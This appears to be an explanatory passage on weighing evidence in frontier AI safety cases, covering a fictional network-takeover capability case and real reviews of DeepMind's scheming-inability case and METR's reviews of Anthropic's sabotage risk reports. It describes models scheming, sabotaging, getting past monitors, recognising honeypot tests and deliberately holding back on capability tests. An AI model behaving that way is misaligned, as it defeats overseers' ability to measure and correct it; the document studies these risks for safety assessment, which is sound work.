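The security researcher's one-page report was admissible as an adverse result, so the developer had to look into it. The developer's records show that the researcher used the new version. The reviewer then asks an independent tester to rerun the attack on the researcher's network, and the model takes over the network again.

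The reviewer thinks this rerun would succeed 60% of the time if the model were capable. It might also succeed 5% of the time with an incapable model, because the network had an unintended shortcut or the researcher's instructions gave more help than anyone noticed. The reviewer gives the original report no separate weight, since it describes the same attack.

In the rerun, 24 of the 40 capable models that failed the well-run test would succeed, as would 38 of the 760 incapable ones. The probability that the model is capable is therefore 24 out of 62, or 38.7%.

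A rule that excluded every poorly documented result would have stopped the reviewer from ordering the rerun. In the earlier example, releasing an incapable model was worth 10, releasing a capable one -90, and holding a model back 0. At a 5.0% probability that the model is capable, release has an expected value of 5.0, so the reviewer would have approved it. At 38.7%, the expected value is -28.7. The rule could also have hurt the developer, because a failed rerun would have lowered the probability to 2.2%.

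The treatment of the puzzle tests still affects the answer after the rerun.

| How the reviewer treats the puzzle tests | Before the rerun | After the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes them | 5.0% | 38.7% |
| Counts them as one observation | 4.1% | 34.0% |
| Allows for a shared flaw, as above | 3.4% | 30.0% |
| Counts them as five independent results | 1.9% | 18.6% |

A failure on the well-run test followed by a success in the rerun would happen with only 12% of capable models and about 5% of incapable ones. Because this combination is unlikely either way, the reviewer should suspect that one of the assumptions is wrong. For example, the well-run test may have used a network with a defence that the researcher's network lacked.

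### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves out the puzzle tests.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Before the rerun | After the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 10% to 40% | 2.3% to 12.3% | 21.9% to 62.7% |
| Capable model fails the well-run test | 20% | 10% to 40% | 2.6% to 9.5% | 24.0% to 55.8% |
| Incapable model fails the well-run test | 95% | 99% to 85% | 4.8% to 5.6% | 37.7% to 41.4% |
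| Rerun succeeds with a capable model | 60% | 30% to 90% | 5.0% | 24.0% to 48.6% |
| Rerun succeeds with an incapable model | 5% | 15% to 1% | 5.0% | 17.4% to 75.9% |

The last row has the widest range of results because false successes are rare and hard to estimate. A reviewer can easily be wrong by a factor of three about a 5% rate, but not about a 95% one. Kouremetis's audit, in which more than a third of the passes involved cheating, suggests that 15% is plausible.

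The most useful next step is therefore to read the transcript of the rerun. If it shows the model taking over the network with no help and no shortcut, the developer's claim is false and the reviewer can stop calculating. If the model used a shortcut that real networks lack, the rerun provides little evidence and the reviewer goes back to the earlier estimate of about 5.0%.

Reading transcripts won't settle the starting probability. Two reviewers who start at 10% and 40% will end at 22% and 63% after seeing the same evidence, so each should write down where they started and why. They would make the same decision in this case, because no single change in the table brings the final figure below the 10% at which release becomes worthwhile. But combining a starting probability of 10% with a false success rate of 15% brings it down to 8.6%.

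### How doubt accumulates

So far the reviewer has considered one claim, but a full safety case depends on many. Bloomfield and Rushby's older method multiplies the confidence in each claim, so overall confidence falls quickly as claims are added. With ten independent claims held at 95% each, the confidence that all ten are true is about 60%.

If the claims are not independent, the probability that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no two claims can be false together, because their ten 5% chances of being false then add up to 50%. It is 95% if the claims are all true or all false together. A shared weakness therefore makes several necessary claims more likely to all be true than you would get by multiplying their probabilities, whereas it makes several results, like those of the puzzle tests, worse evidence for a claim than they appear to be.

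*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied this kind of arithmetic to a small part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within five days, and the developer must shut the model down within one more. For illustration, the researchers set their confidence in these three stages at 60%, 90% and 80%. They also assigned probabilities to four linking claims, which justify the steps in the argument. Such a link could be doubted because a developer might pass a drill of its emergency protocol but not follow the protocol in a real emergency.

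Multiplying the seven probabilities gave 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave a negative number that the researchers rounded up to zero. To reach 95% for this one fragment, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts. They thought this would be extremely hard, especially for forecasts such as whether executives would take a model offline despite the cost.

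These methods also penalise thoroughness, because each extra claim can only lower the total. A developer that states ten assumptions will get a lower total than one that makes the same ten but states only five. A reviewer shouldn't use the totals to compare safety cases unless the cases are equally detailed.

The researchers also looked for a repeatable way to produce the probabilities. They set up a panel of 50 instances of GPT-4o mini, gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst, and had them revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. It then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was sound. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the defeater that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, was 19%.

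The estimates varied by only a few percentage points when the researchers repeated the whole procedure. But all 50 panellists were the same model and probably had the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 separate experts would be.

A safety case leaves less doubt when it has several independent arguments and needs only one of them to work. Three independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of failing will all fail only once in a thousand cases. Anthropic had hoped to argue this way about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the plan, which was to show separately that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, did not intend to, and would be caught if it tried.

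None of the three arguments was strong enough. Without monitoring, the models could already do a fair amount of harm. Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out rare lapses. He also thought no frontier developer had all the infrastructure needed to be sure of catching sabotage. Anthropic instead defended a few dozen smaller claims and used them to argue that each of nine routes to catastrophe was unlikely. The work took about six months, much of it spent asking who would notice if a model did something strange. Bowman calls the result a "risk report" because "safety case" suggests more rigour than AI safety has reached.

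### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows how outside reviewers handled dependence and doubt in a real safety case. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total, and had little contact with Google DeepMind.

DeepMind's top-level claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

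The reviewers judged whether the tasks measured the right ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether that result would carry over to deployment. For both stealth and situational awareness, they found moderate support for the narrow claim about the test tasks and weak support for the claim about deployment.

The reviewers also found less evidence than one would expect from the number of tests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get past a monitor. Two others were weak evidence against the claim.

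The reviewers had another reason not to publish numerical estimates, besides the subjectivity and the overlap. A formula would have added precision to the step of combining the results, which was the least in doubt. The main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would hold in deployment.

Screening each test for admissibility would probably not have changed these findings. DeepMind had published its tests and identified the model, and most of the results had some bearing on the claim. The two tests that counted against DeepMind measured stealth poorly, so a strict reviewer might have excluded them, making DeepMind's evidence look slightly better. An admissibility rule with a lower bar for adverse results would have kept them.

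Screening could not have repaired the argument itself either. The reviewers pointed out that people have caused enormous damage without stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. If a model could do similar damage through an ordinary software change, even perfect evidence that it lacked stealth would not show that it was safe.

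Screening the safety case as a whole would have helped more. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", described the complete system or specified who would use it. The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, and they included losses above $1 billion. They noted that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. That would have saved some of the four person-months, though they would still have had to weigh the tests once DeepMind replied.

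### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models as of summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low.

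METR rated whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported each claim, and whether METR itself agreed. It graded its objections by their effect on the conclusion. A "minor" issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a "significant" one created real uncertainty about a claim, and a "critical" one was likely to change the conclusion. METR discounted weak evidence but did not exclude it, so this was a one-step review.

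METR gave some of the evidence very little weight. Anthropic had cited how easily malicious prompts tricked Claude Opus 4 as a sign that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. METR thought this was "barely any evidence", since a capable model can also be easy to trick. Anthropic had also reported that its auditors found the bad behaviour in a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. METR replied that this behaviour was common and easy to trigger, so finding it was weak evidence that the auditors would catch something rare or subtle.

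METR's questions also changed the evidence. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had weighed the first answer without asking for details would have given it too much credit. METR still had to take a good deal on trust. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power, and it had interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers.

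By March 2026, METR was reviewing a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had more serious doubts about the evidence. Anthropic had tested the model with honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) called such results "not very informative" unless Anthropic also studied how often the model recognised the tests and how that changed its behaviour. METR was uncertain about the claim that the model very probably could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

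The evidence that the model had limited abilities came mainly from a survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. But five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. The final count could still be right, but a reviewer who saw only that count would give it too much weight.

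In one case, Anthropic told METR privately that its own experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undiscovered faults. Using the flaw in both ways isn't double counting, because mistakes on one test are evidence about how carefully the same people ran the others.

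Anthropic had set aside the results of another test because it had not elicited the model's abilities properly. METR asked for the score anyway and learned that it was low. The score was worth requesting because a high one, despite poor elicitation, would have been strong adverse evidence.

METR also used evidence from outside the report. It was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without one is weak evidence against rare catastrophes, but it does count against the idea that testers had missed something obvious.

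A safety case can reach a true conclusion without enough evidence to establish it, as a review from May 2026 illustrates. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. A reviewer in this position should reject the safety case as written, even if the model is probably safe, and ask the developer to add the missing evidence.

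Outsiders can't always follow how METR weighs evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about what the redacted evidence showed.

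### Setting the standard by the severity of harm

A probability of 5.0% may be low enough for one decision and far too high for another. If releasing an incapable model gains B and releasing a capable one loses L, release is worthwhile when:

Probability that the model is capable < B / (B + L)

In the fictional case, B is 10 and L is 90, so the limit is 10%. A more damaging takeover would raise L and lower the limit, to 2% if L were 490 and to 0.01% if L were 99,990. B and L are hard to estimate, but a developer that chooses a limit without estimating them is still making an implicit judgement about how much harm is worth risking.

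The reviewers of DeepMind's case decided how strong a case had to be by considering how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems were exposed to it, and whether anyone could control it once it started. For a hacking model, exposure depends on how many people can use the model. Control depends partly on how the model is released, since a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded. A developer with middling evidence might therefore be justified in running a small supervised trial but not in publishing the model's weights.

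Car and aircraft makers can consult standards that set the amount of assurance required for each level of risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. They should at least publish their threshold before testing starts, so that they can't adjust it to fit the result.

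For the most severe harms, no number of capability tests will be sufficient if a capable model might hold back in all of them. If the initial probability that the model is capable were 20%, and a capable model had even a 1% chance of holding back in every test, the probability that it is capable would stay above 0.2% however many tests it failed. The developer would then need another kind of evidence, or safeguards strong enough to prevent serious harm even if the model is capable.

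A developer can also set a stricter limit that triggers precautions before the risk becomes unacceptable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are consistent, because an early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low.

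The reviewer of the fictional case could set a limit of 2% for an unrestricted release and 10% for a supervised trial. On the well-run test alone, the developer would get the supervised trial. If the reviewer counted the five puzzle tests as independent, the probability would drop to 1.9% and the developer would wrongly get an unrestricted release. After the rerun of the researcher's attack, the developer should get neither the release nor the trial.
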